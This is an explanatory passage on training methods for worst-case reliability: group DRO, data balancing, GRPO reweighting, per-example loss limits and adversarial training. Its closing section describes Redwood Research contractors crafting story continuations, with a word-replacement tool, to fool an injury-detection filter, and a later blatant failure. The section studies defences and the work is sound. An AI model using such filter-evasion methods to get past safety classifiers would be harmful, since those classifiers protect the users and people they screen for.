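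Small groups still generalized less well. In the regularized Waterbirds model, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a tunable constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the smallest group, the 56 images of waterbirds on land, and 0.03 to the loss for the largest, which has 3,498 images. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only about 1 point.

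A simpler alternative is to fix the weights in advance so that every group counts equally. After tuning each method, Sagawa and colleagues found that fixed weights came within 3 to 6 points of group DRO on the two image datasets. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy was 64.8% with fixed weights, 77.7% with group DRO and 66.4% with average-case training. For convex losses, the model with the lowest worst-group loss also minimizes the average loss under some fixed weighting, but finding that weighting is as hard as solving the original problem. For neural networks, there may be no such weighting. In an artificial example with two data points, group DRO reaches a worst loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting leads to a worst loss of 1.0.

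The developer doesn't need to define the groups perfectly. In a CelebA test, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups instead of 4. Group DRO trained with these groups had a worst-group accuracy of 78.9% on the original four, compared with 86.7% when trained with the correct groups and 37.8% for average-case training.

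### Why reweighting single examples is not enough

Labeling groups takes work, so a developer might prefer an adversary that reweights individual examples. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, show that a broad class of such methods ranks models no differently from average error. In these methods, the adversary gives each example i a weight rᵢ. The weights must average 1 and satisfy

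(1/N) Σᵢ φ(rᵢ) ≤ δ

Here φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0, such as (r − 1)², and δ limits how far the weights can move away from 1.

The theorem applies when the loss is simply right or wrong. The adversary can then do harm only by moving weight from right answers to wrong ones. All wrong answers are equally useful for this purpose, so the result depends only on how many there are. With φ(r) = (r − 1)² and an average error of e, the worst reweighted error is

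e + √(δe(1 − e))

The worst reweighted error rises with the average error e until it reaches 100%. A model with a lower average error therefore has a lower worst reweighted error, unless both models make enough errors for the adversary to put all the weight on them, in which case both are at 100%.

Known groups change this, because the adversary must give every example in a group the same weight. Models A, B and C from the earlier comparison, where 10% of inputs are hard, show the difference. With δ = 0.5, the errors are:

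| Model | Average error | Worst reweighting of single examples | Worst reweighting of the two groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.9% | 17.6% | 10.1% | 30% |
| B | 8.0% | 27.2% | 8.0% | 8% |
| C | 4.2% | 18.4% | 6.7% | 15% |

Reweighting individual examples ranks the models in the same order as average error does, with model A best and model B worst. Reweighting the groups raises the hard group's share from 10% to at most 31%, which makes model C the best. Group DRO doesn't limit how much the group weights can change, so it selects model B.

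Training uses a smooth loss, so reweighting individual examples changes the model. But for yes-or-no tasks, Hu and colleagues show that ordinary training with a steeper loss could produce the same model. A steeper loss penalizes the largest errors more, which makes the model more sensitive to outliers without making it robust to a different mix of inputs.

They also compared the methods using linear classifiers on eight datasets. Reweighting individual examples raised the average error on all eight and lowered the error under the worst mix of classes on only two. Reweighting whole classes lowered the error under the worst mix on seven. On Adult, a census dataset, this error fell from 30.4% to 19.1%, while average error rose from 15.3% to 18.7%.

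### Balancing the data

Developers who know the groups can also balance the training data. Subsampling discards examples at random until every group is the same size as the smallest one. On Waterbirds, this leaves only 224 of the 4,795 images. Reweighting keeps all the examples but draws from each group equally often.

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared these methods with group DRO and with Just Train Twice, which doesn't use group labels in training. Just Train Twice briefly trains one model, then trains a second on data in which the examples the first got wrong appear many times. The assumption is that those examples come mostly from groups where the shortcut fails. Another option without group labels is to balance only the classes, such as blond and not blond. The comparison also included CivilComments, a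 dataset of online comments labeled toxic or not. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-case training | No | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% |
| Reweighting classes | No | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Reweighting groups | Yes | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
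| Subsampling groups | Yes | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

MultiNLI was the only dataset where group DRO was clearly better than balancing the data. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that this is because few of its sentences contain the misleading words, so a model still has to learn other features to do well. Balancing removes the shortcut completely, but it discards or underuses most of the data. On the other three datasets, subsampling did about as well as group DRO and took about a seventh of the time per pass.

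Average-case training also did much better in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments than in Sagawa and colleagues'. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 85.5%, compared with 60.0% for Sagawa and colleagues' fully trained model. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and chose the combination and stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, which is kept aside for such choices. On Waterbirds, at least, careful tuning can provide most of the improvement that seemed to come from group DRO.

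Large networks can fit every training example, which is why group DRO needs regularization and why reweighting and subsampling behave differently in them. If a network fits every example, changing the weights barely changes what it learns, but removing examples does change it. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found that making models larger increased worst-group error with reweighting but decreased it with subsampling. On CelebA, a large model with subsampling had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for a small model with reweighting. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%.

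### When nobody knows the groups

Just Train Twice doesn't use group labels in training, but it still needs them to choose settings. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, mean worst-group accuracy across the four datasets fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. Group DRO fell from 80.5% to 65.6%, below the 73.5% that average-case training achieved when they used group labels to choose its settings. For these datasets, a developer with a limited labeling budget should therefore label the validation data first.

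The first model's mistakes are also an imperfect guide to hidden groups, because some come from chance or wrong labels, and Just Train Twice repeats those examples too. In Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, the method did no better on average than reweighting the classes, which takes half the training time.

Even labeled validation data may contain too few examples from the worst group. With 20 examples and a true accuracy of 80% on that group, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 9 points, larger than most differences between the methods in the table. Waterbirds avoids this problem because Sagawa and colleagues built a validation set with equal numbers of each bird on each background. They warned that tuning would be noisier if the validation set were as skewed as the training set.

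Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested image classifiers with little data and very small minority groups. They found that there were too few minority examples to choose settings reliably. They also tried to find the groups automatically by clustering maps of which parts of each image had influenced the model's decision, but this worked poorly when the features were complex or the groups very unequal. The most consistent method in their study generates edited versions of training images to break the link between the shortcut and the answer. They used group DRO to correct a model that had already learned a shortcut, so it might have done better if used from the start.

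Another method, deep feature reweighting, keeps an ordinary trained network and retrains only its last layer on a small balanced dataset, which requires group labels for only a few examples. In the published results that *SAGE* (2026) collects, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.9% and its average was 93.3%, so accuracy was almost equal across groups. Group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 89.9% and an average of 92.0%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was similar, at 88.3% for deep feature reweighting and 88.9% for group DRO, but group DRO had the higher average.

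Some methods need no group labels at all, but comparisons still treat them as a separate category. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts methods by whether they use group labels in training, only in validation or not at all, and places Just Train Twice in the validation-only category. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) also marks which methods use group labels at each stage.

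### Grouping prompts by the model's success rate

For reasoning problems, a developer can group prompts by how often the model currently solves them, which requires no human labels. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) at Tencent tried this in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, training Qwen3 language models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 14,000 mathematics problems.

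The method builds on GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and a program marks each one right or wrong. To score an attempt, GRPO takes its reward, subtracts the average reward for that problem, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the problem's rewards. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. GRPO ordinarily gives every problem the same weight and the same number of attempts, which was four in these experiments.

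Panaganti and colleagues sorted the problems into ten groups by recent success and updated the groups as the model improved. They then tested two changes separately. One used exponential weights, as in group DRO, to multiply the scores of attempts in groups with a high recent loss. The other gave each problem between 2 and 12 attempts, depending on its group, while keeping the average at four.

Extra attempts help most in groups where the training signal is noisiest. Panaganti and colleagues show that total noise is lowest when the number of attempts for each group is proportional to the square root of its noise variance. Suppose two equally common groups have variances of 1 and 9, and each gets four attempts. Giving the first group two attempts and the second six keeps the average at four but lowers the average noise from 1.25 to 1.0.

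The main results use pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts is correct. Compared with ordinary GRPO, reweighting raised pass@8 by 9.0% to 13.1%, and reallocating attempts raised it by 9.2% to 10.6%. In absolute terms, the gains were 5 to 7 percentage points. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they may somewhat overstate every method's performance.

### Error on the hardest problems

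A higher average doesn't show that the models became more equally reliable. The only direct test of the worst group was a small study on the MATH benchmark, in which reweighting raised worst-group accuracy on a single attempt from 33.9% to 39.6%. This is evidence that the method can improve worst-group accuracy, but it doesn't show that the gap between groups narrows, since easier groups may have gained just as much.

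Panaganti and colleagues did not report benchmark errors by difficulty level, but their benchmarks differ in difficulty. In every run, models were least accurate on AIME, an American mathematics competition. The table shows average accuracy over eight attempts on AIME and on MATH 500, a set of generally easier problems.

| Model size | Training | MATH 500 | AIME | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
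| 1.7 billion | Ordinary GRPO | 50.6% | 5.4% | 45.2 |
| 1.7 billion | Reweighting | 63.2% | 6.9% | 56.3 |
| 1.7 billion | Reallocating attempts | 64.0% | 7.5% | 56.5 |
| 4 billion | Ordinary GRPO | 72.1% | 11.3% | 60.8 |
| 4 billion | Reweighting | 75.8% | 12.9% | 62.9 |
| 4 billion | Reallocating attempts | 75.2% | 14.0% | 61.2 |
| 8 billion | Ordinary GRPO | 73.5% | 14.4% | 59.1 |
| 8 billion | Reweighting | 76.2% | 16.0% | 60.1 |
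| 8 billion | Reallocating attempts | 77.9% | 15.6% | 62.3 |

Both methods improved accuracy on AIME at every size, but the gap widened in all six comparisons. The AIME gains are also uncertain, because they amount to only one or two more correct answers on the 60 problems from two years of the competition. The methods probably lowered error a little on hard problems and more on easier ones.

GRPO's scoring helps explain this. If all four attempts at a problem fail, they get the same reward, so each scores zero. Multiplying zero by a larger weight changes nothing, so reweighting can't help with problems the model never solves. Extra attempts can help if success is rare but possible. With a 1% chance per attempt, the model has a 4% chance of at least one success in four attempts and an 11% chance in twelve.

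The loss that sets the weights is also a poor measure of difficulty. The scores for each problem add up to zero, so at the start of an update the average loss is about the same for easy and hard problems, apart from a small penalty for moving away from the original model. Early in training, the weights were higher for problems that the model solved more often than the typical problem in the data. Panaganti and colleagues describe these problems as the frontier of what the model can learn. Training on them is sensible, but they aren't the worst group. At the end of the 1.7-billion-parameter run, about 45% of the training problems were still in the group with the lowest success rate. In the 8-billion-parameter run, that group had almost disappeared by step 430.

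Training on hard problems can even make small models worse at them. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on MATH problems, which are rated 1 to 5 for difficulty. They trained one version of each model on all five levels and another only on levels 1 to 3.

The easy-only version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model was more accurate on level 4 (29.0% against 24.9%) and level 5 (14.9% against 12.5%), although this training included no problems from either level. It also needed about 45% as many training steps. The smaller dataset doesn't explain the difference, because a random sample of the same size from all five levels gave worse results than the full data. Yadav and colleagues suggest that the hardest problems mostly added noise to training because the models so rarely solved them.

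The effect was weaker in the 3-billion-parameter model. Its overall accuracy was 46.9% with easy-only training and 47.0% with training on all levels. Easy-only training raised accuracy on level 4 from 36.7% to 38.1% but lowered it on level 1 from 75.8% to 70.9%, so part of the narrower gap came from doing worse on easy problems. Yadav and colleagues expect the pattern to reverse in models with 70 billion parameters or more, but did not test any. In most runs they updated only a small set of added parameters, although updating all of the smallest model's parameters gave similar results.

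Before giving a hard group more weight, a developer can run the model on each problem, say, 100 times and check how often it succeeds. If it sometimes succeeds, extra attempts or more weight may lower the group's error. If it almost never succeeds, using a larger model or training on easier related problems is more promising.

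## Training with a loss limit on every example

Group DRO needs a list of groups. A developer can do without one by treating each training example as its own region and requiring the loss on every example to stay below a limit ε. Ramirez and colleagues call this feasible learning. In its basic form there is nothing to minimize, and any model is acceptable if

ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) ≤ ε for every i from 1 to N

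This is the error-limit goal applied to single examples, so the losses need not be equal.

With the logarithmic loss, also called cross-entropy, a limit of ε requires the model to give the correct answer a probability of at least e^(−ε). A limit of 0.51 requires a probability of at least 60%. Since that is more than half, the correct answer is always the model's first choice. A limit of 2.3 requires only 10%, and a limit of 0 requires certainty.

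### How the multipliers work

Training needs a single quantity to work on, so Ramirez and colleagues combine the N limits into a Lagrangian, a weighted sum of the amounts by which the losses exceed the limit:

L(f, λ) = Σᵢ λᵢ (ℓᵢ(f) − ε), with every λᵢ ≥ 0

Here ℓᵢ(f) is the loss on example i, and λᵢ is that example's multiplier. The model changes to make L smaller, while the multipliers change to make it larger. All multipliers start at zero, and training repeats three steps:

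1. Compute the loss on each example in a small batch.
2. Replace each λᵢ in the batch with λᵢ + η(ℓᵢ − ε), or with zero if the result is negative. The step size η controls how fast the multipliers change.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the sum of the losses, each weighted by its multiplier.

Take an easy and a hard example, with invented losses of 0.71 and 1.51, a limit of 0.51 and η = 0.5.

| | Easy example | Hard example |
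|---|---|---|
| Loss at the start | 0.71 | 1.51 |
| Multiplier after the first update | 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.5 × 1.00 = 0.50 |
| Loss after the model changes | 0.31 | 1.21 |
| Multiplier after the second update | 0.10 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0 | 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.85 |

In the first round, the hard example has five times the weight of the easy one. In the second, the easy example has no weight because its loss is below the limit. If its loss rises back above 0.51, its multiplier becomes positive again. Average-case training would instead keep lowering the easy example's loss toward zero.

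Multipliers react with a delay. Suppose the hard example's loss then drops to 0.31. Its multiplier falls by only 0.10 per update, so it takes nine updates to reach zero, and until then training keeps lowering a loss that already meets the limit. In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) use a variant called the augmented Lagrangian, which sets an example's weight to λᵢ + 2a(ℓᵢ − ε), or to zero if that is negative. With a = 1, the hard example's weight would drop from 0.85 to 0.45 as soon as its loss reached 0.31. They chose this variant mainly because neural networks are not convex, so the solution of the plain Lagrangian problem may not solve the original one.

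The extra cost is small. Each example needs one stored number, and the model's update is an ordinary weighted training step.

### Results with a strict limit

Ramirez and colleagues first tested the method on CIFAR-10, whose 50,000 training photographs fall into ten classes. Average-case training reached 93.2% accuracy on test data. Feasible learning reached 91.8% with a loss limit of 0.51 and 92.7% with a limit of 0, in the same number of passes through the data. A model can therefore learn even when training doesn't minimize average loss.

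However, the model did not become more reliable on its worst examples. Its largest test loss rose from 12.8 with average-case training to about 15 with the limit of 0.51. The model also exceeded the limit on the training data, where its largest loss was about 5, compared with 2.4 for average-case training. The network can fit almost all of these photographs, so the limit was achievable or nearly so, but the algorithm did not find a model that met it.

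In the second, deliberately harder test, the model had to estimate people's ages from 4,438 photographs, with a limit of 0 on the squared error. No model can meet that limit, because the data contain duplicate photographs labeled with different ages. Multipliers for such examples grow without bound and can destabilize training. With ages scaled to a variance of 1, the largest squared error on test data rose from 11.11 to 12.39, and the average from 0.42 to 0.47. In a second set of runs with the same limit, the largest error again rose by about 1, but the average fell from 0.45 to 0.41, so the effect on the average is uncertain.

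### Slack variables

Ramirez and colleagues repair this by allowing each example to exceed the limit by its own amount uᵢ, called a slack variable, and penalizing the squares of these amounts:

minimize (α/2) Σᵢ uᵢ², subject to ℓᵢ(f) ≤ ε + uᵢ and uᵢ ≥ 0

The algorithm is nearly the same, except that each update now also subtracts ηλᵢ/α from the multiplier, so the multiplier can no longer grow forever. If an example's loss stays 1.2 above the limit and α = 0.5, its multiplier settles at 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6.

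The table compares the methods on both tasks with a limit of 0. Smaller values of α make the multipliers decay faster.

| Training | Photographs: accuracy | Photographs: largest test loss | Ages: average test error | Ages: largest test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-case | 93.2% | 12.8 | 0.42 | 11.1 |
| Strict limit | 92.7% | 16.1 | 0.47 | 12.4 |
| Slack, α = 0.1 | 92.8% | 15.0 | 0.44 | 10.9 |
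| Slack, α = 0.01 | 92.8% | 12.5 | 0.42 | 11.3 |
| Slack, α = 0.001 | 92.8% | 7.2 | 0.38 | 11.4 |

On ages, slack undid the damage from the strict limit and, with the right α, lowered the average error below that of average-case training. It barely reduced the largest error, which was 10.8 at the best α. That is only 0.3 below average-case training, and results varied by about 1 between runs of the same method.

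On photographs, slack cut the largest loss by more than half, but the model got 7.2% of answers wrong, slightly more than the 6.8% with average-case training. It was less confident when it was wrong. A loss of 12.8 means that the model gave the correct class a probability of about 3 in a million, and a loss of 7.2 means about 7 in 10,000. This improvement helps only people who use the probabilities as well as the answers.

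In theory, α shouldn't matter, because it multiplies the whole penalty and so doesn't change which model is best. It matters in practice because training is short. On the photographs, each multiplier gets 200 updates with η = 0.0001. With α = 1, the decay removes about 2% of a multiplier over the whole run, so slack has almost no effect. With α = 0.001, it removes 10% at every update. The results therefore depend on training details as well as the stated goal, and Ramirez and colleagues warn that finding a good α may take extensive tuning.

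The same slack method gave more encouraging results on language models. Ramirez and colleagues tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other. The loss on a pair is low when training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one. Compared with average-case training, the largest test loss fell from 3.40 to 2.69 and there were fewer very high losses, but the average loss rose from 0.395 to 0.424. The pattern was the same for Zephyr, a smaller model, whose largest loss fell from 7.4 to 5.4. Llama's largest loss was still above 0.69, which means that tuning made the preferred response in that pair less likely relative to the other one.

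### When a sample is enough

Feasible learning gives no rule for choosing between models that meet the limit. Boero and colleagues propose everywhere learning, which chooses the one among them with the lowest average loss. It also applies the limit to all inputs that the data source can produce, except a set with probability zero, rather than only to the training examples. A developer sees only a sample of those inputs, so Boero and colleagues ask when a sample is enough.

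In their definition, a class of models is learnable if, for every tolerance τ and every failure probability δ, some number of examples is enough for any data source. With probability at least 1 − δ, training on that many examples must return a model that meets two conditions:

- Its average loss is within τ of P*, the lowest average loss of any model that meets the limit everywhere.
- Its loss is within the limit on at least a share 1 − τ of inputs.

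In *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, Chamon and Ribeiro (2020) used a weaker first condition, which required only that the average loss be no more than τ above P*. They proved that, under this definition, adding limits does not make learning harder, as measured by the number of examples needed. Boero and colleagues also rule out an average loss far below P*, because a model with such a loss has lowered its average by breaking the limit on inputs missing from the sample.

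Limits on average loss can also be too strict when they are enforced on a sample. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) constructs a case where the best model meets two average limits exactly. Chance variation in the sample almost always makes this model appear to break one of them, so training rejects it for a model with twice the average loss. This can't happen with a limit on every example, because a model that meets the limit everywhere also meets it on any sample. Enforcing the limit on a sample can then only be too lenient.

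How lenient it is depends on the multipliers. Boero and colleagues show that the ideal multiplier for an input is a ratio. The numerator is how much the best achievable average loss depends on enforcing the limit there, and the denominator is how likely the input is to appear in the data. A very large multiplier therefore belongs to an input that strongly affects the solution but that the sample will probably miss. If no ideal multiplier exceeds some number γ, the error in the estimated optimum of the Lagrangian problem is at most

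2ζ₀ + γζ

where ζ₀ and ζ are the largest gaps between sample averages and true averages, for the loss being minimized and the loss being limited. Both gaps shrink as the sample grows. If both are 0.01, the bound is 0.03 for γ = 1 and 1.02 for γ = 100. For neural networks, the guarantee about the model's own average loss includes a further error that more data does not reduce, although it is smaller for more flexible models.

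A one-dimensional example illustrates training with unbounded multipliers. The task is to choose the number θ that minimizes the loss (θ − 1)², subject to θ ≤ x for every input x between 0 and 1. Inputs can be arbitrarily close to 0, so the correct choice is θ = 0, with a loss of 1. Training on N sampled inputs sets θ to the smallest of them, because meeting that limit meets all the others.

If the inputs are spread evenly, the smallest of 1,000 is typically about 0.001, and the error in the loss is about 0.002. This error shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of inputs. If inputs near 0 are so rare that the chance of one below x is about e^(−1/x), the smallest of 1,000 is about 0.14, and the error is about 0.27. With a million inputs, the error is still about 0.14. It shrinks only in proportion to 1/log N, and it would shrink even more slowly if inputs near 0 were rarer. No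 fixed number of examples is enough for every data source, so the problem isn't learnable in Boero and colleagues' sense.

The second condition holds in both cases. Whatever the distribution, only about one new input in N is smaller than the smallest of N sampled inputs, so θ breaks the limit on about 1/N of inputs. The problem in the second case is the size of the violations, which can reach 0.14 with 1,000 examples.

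### Clipping

Boero and colleagues' remedy is to clip the multipliers, replacing any value above γ with γ. They prove that this is equivalent to adding slack with a penalty of γ per unit. Training then breaks the limit on an example when meeting it would raise the rest of the objective by more than the penalty. Penalizing squared slack tends to spread violations over many examples, because the penalty on small violations is tiny, whereas a linear penalty tends to concentrate them on a few.

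In the one-dimensional example with evenly spread inputs, clipping at γ gives θ = 2/(2 + γ) when the sample is large. With γ = 18, θ is 0.1, which breaks the limit on 10% of inputs by up to 0.1. With γ = 198, θ is 0.01, which breaks it on 1%. A higher γ keeps the solution closer to the original requirement but needs more data, because γ multiplies the sampling error.

Boero and colleagues tested clipping on a classifier that predicts whether a team of AI agents passing work to one another, called a workflow, will solve a coding task. Most of the tasks came from the MBPP collection and far fewer from HumanEval. The unclipped multipliers were larger for HumanEval, as the theory predicts for rare inputs.

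| Change from average-case training, with multipliers clipped at 1 | HumanEval (rare) | MBPP (common) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +10.0% | −0.7% |
| Loss | −11.2% | +41.1% |

These are relative changes, so an accuracy of 60% would become 66%. The classifier gained much more accuracy on the rare source than it lost on the common one. The large rise in loss on MBPP means the classifier became less confident in answers that mostly stayed correct. For example, if it had given the correct answer a probability of 90%, a loss 41% higher would correspond to 86%. This matters mainly to people who rely on the probability rather than only the yes-or-no prediction.

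The experiment is good evidence that limits on single examples can help a rare region even when nobody has labeled it as rare, but it tested only one small classifier on one task. Even without clipping, where the limits constrained losses most tightly, the highest test losses were around 1.5, which corresponds to a 22% probability for the correct answer, so those predictions were still wrong.

### Limits in language model fine-tuning

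Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro applied the method to small language models, using the limits for requirements other than accuracy. In the safety task, the probability of a refusal could not fall below a minimum on any unsafe prompt or exceed a maximum on any safe one. Within those limits, training kept the model close to a helpful but unsafe version. The other two tasks were deciding when to call a software tool and ranking passages of text. In the ranking task, the model had to score the relevant passage above the others while favoring short ones.

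They compared a limit on each example's loss with a limit on the average loss. The table shows the average constraint loss among the worst 5% of test examples, along with the quantity that training minimized. Lower values are better throughout, but the units differ between tasks.

| Task | Worst 5%, average limit | Worst 5%, limit on every example | Objective, average limit | Objective, limit on every example |
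|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking passages | 120 | 2.4 | 42 | 8.2 |
| Calling tools | 18 | 9.4 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Safety | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Limits on every example reduced the worst violations in all three tasks. They also improved the objective in two tasks, but in the third, tool calling, the difference was within the variation between runs. In the ranking task, neither tightening the average limit nor raising a fixed penalty reduced the largest violations. Both methods apply the same pressure to every example, so they mostly improve examples that were already acceptable.

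The safety model refused every unsafe prompt in one held-out set, but its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by about 5%. Other methods that refused as often lowered the win rate by about 9%. On a second set of unsafe prompts, a classifier judged 96% of the model's responses harmless. Adding slack made the model more helpful but lowered this figure to 77% or 60%, depending on how heavily training penalized slack. Slack is therefore a poor choice for a requirement that must always hold.

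### Wrong labels and unpredictable outcomes

Mislabeled examples get large multipliers, as hard ones do, because their loss stays high. If a photograph of a cat is labeled "dog", a loss limit of 0.51 requires the model to give "dog" a probability of at least 60%. Training can meet this limit by memorizing the photograph or by changing how the model classifies similar cats. Average-case training of a large network also memorizes wrong labels, and it keeps raising their probability past 60%, but it gives them no more weight than any other example. With a loss limit, the multiplier on a mislabeled example grows until the model meets the limit.

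Large multipliers can help people find such examples. In the age data, Ramirez and colleagues found large multipliers on a blurred photograph, an unusually old person, and a person who appeared more than once with different ages. The model had memorized these examples, so their final losses were low and could not have been used to find them. In a simple two-class problem, the largest multipliers belonged to correctly labeled points near the boundary between the classes. A large multiplier can therefore mean that an example is mislabeled, hard or rare, and someone has to look at the example to find out which.

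Clipping doesn't distinguish mislabeled examples from rare correct ones either. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 training examples are mislabeled and another 50 are correct examples from a rare region. If all 150 multipliers reach the cap, the mislabeled examples have twice as much total weight as the rare ones. A lower cap would reduce the influence of both. Checking the 150 examples by hand would be better, and it wouldn't take long for a dataset of this size.

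Irreducible error causes a problem even when every label is right. Take again the patients with identical records, of whom 70% survive. A limit of 0.51 would require the model to give survival at least 60% for those who lived and death at least 60% for those who died. It can't do both, because the records are the same. The training method then determines the probability of survival that the model reports:

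| Training | Reported probability of survival |
|---|---|
| Average-case | 70% |
| Lowest average loss, with a limit of 0.51 and multipliers clipped at 1 | 60% |
| Limit of 0.51 with squared slack | 53% |
| Tightest limit that any model can meet for every patient (0.69) | 50% |

Only a model trained on average loss reports the true frequency. The more strongly training enforces the limit on each example, the closer the model's predicted probability moves to 50%, which is useless to a doctor. Limits on single examples therefore suit tasks where the input determines the answer, such as mathematics or code with reliable tests. For uncertain outcomes, it makes more sense to limit the average loss in each region, as long as the limit is above the region's irreducible error.

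### What the limit promises for new inputs

A model that meets the loss limit on its training data may still exceed it on new data. On CIFAR-10, the model trained with a limit of 0.51 classified 99.8% of training photographs correctly but only 91.8% of test photographs. Every misclassified photograph exceeds the limit, because the correct class then has a probability of at most 50%, so at least 8% of test photographs exceeded it.

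Boero and colleagues' theorems bound the share of new inputs whose loss exceeds the limit, but not how far the loss exceeds it. They apply only if the new inputs come from the same source as the training data and the model meets the limit on every training example, which a model trained with slack or clipping may not do.

The guarantee also doesn't restrict where the violations occur. As with average error, they could all fall in one rare region, so a limit on every training example protects such regions less than it seems to.

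Chamon and Ribeiro's result also requires too many examples to be practical for large models. The number needed is on the order of d/τ², where d is the VC dimension of the class of models. With d = 10,000 and τ = 1%, that is about 100 million, and large neural networks have a far higher d. Testing the finished model takes far fewer examples, however the developer trained it. If 300 fresh examples from a region include no violations, that is enough to bound the share of violations there at about 1%.

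## Searching for failures that test sets miss

Someone has to think of a region before they can test 300 fresh examples from it. Suppose a model always fails in a region nobody has thought of, which receives one query in a million. A random test of 100,000 questions would have about a 90% chance of including none of those queries. But a service with ten million queries a day would fail there about ten times a day, and an attacker who knew the region could make it fail every time. Training against the worst group can't help if nobody has named the group, nor can a limit on every training example if the inputs are missing from the data.

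Adversarial training looks for such regions deliberately, by repeating four steps:

1. Search for inputs on which the current model fails.
2. Label them with the correct answers.
3. Train the model on them together with ordinary data.
4. Search again for failures of the new model.

### Small changes and open-ended search

In image recognition, the search usually covers small changes to existing images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the goal as

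min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, E for the average over images x with labels y, and δ for a change from the allowed set S. In the experiments, S contains all changes that move each pixel by at most 8/255 of the color scale, which people barely notice. To approximate the inner maximum, the training program starts from a small random change. It then takes ten steps, each moving every pixel by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss, and cuts back any change beyond 8/255. The model trains on the changed image with the original label. Each update takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

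This objective takes the worst case around each image, then averages over images. A rare or difficult kind of image therefore has no more influence than in average-case training.

A low error on altered training images also doesn't guarantee a low error on new ones. For ordinary error, if a class of models has a finite VC dimension, enough data will produce a model close to the best in the class. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, cite a 2019 proof that this guarantee fails for worst-case error. They show that it can fail even for a milder goal, which counts an example as an error only if more than a set share of the possible changes fool the model. The guarantee does hold for certain smoother losses between the average and the worst case.

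In open-ended search, people or models can write entirely new inputs, with no limit on how far they differ from existing data. This can find failures that small changes to existing inputs would miss, but the new inputs have no labels, so someone has to judge the correct answer for each one.

### Redwood Research's injury filter

Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, used open-ended search to train their filter for sentences that describe injuries. Contractors tried to write a three-sentence story extract and a continuation that described an injury but that the filter would score as almost certainly harmless.

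Very low failure rates are hard to measure directly, so the researchers instead measured the failure rate on examples written to fool a filter and the time people needed to find a new failure. They trained in three rounds. Contractors first wrote 1,492 examples by hand, and a language model then paraphrased these into 12,514 more. For the last 4,904 examples, contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements.

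The time needed to find a failure roughly doubled, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. Later filters also caught more of the examples aimed at earlier ones. Examples that fooled the final filter fooled earlier filters nearly as often, so most of its remaining failures were old ones that training had not removed.

On ordinary test data, the filter missed 2 injurious sentences before adversarial training and 2 after. With so few misses, the test could not have detected even a halving of the failure rate.

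In September 2022, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* called the tone of the original announcement too positive. After the paper came out, a researcher found a blatant failure in about 40 minutes, and the filter gave it only a 0.10% probability of being injurious. The team suspected that much of the measured gain came from the filter recognizing telltale signs of the contractors' examples, which would not make it safer on other inputs. The filter had also learned little from those examples. At a 50% cutoff, it passed more than 99% of held-out examples written with the tool, although most of them were injurious.

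Redwood Research suggested paying contractors to find blatant failures instead of borderline ones, and retraining the model after each small batch so that the contractors couldn't keep reusing the same trick. It did not treat the result as proof that adversarial training fails, because a larger model and better choices might have led to a much stronger result.

### Superhuman Go programs

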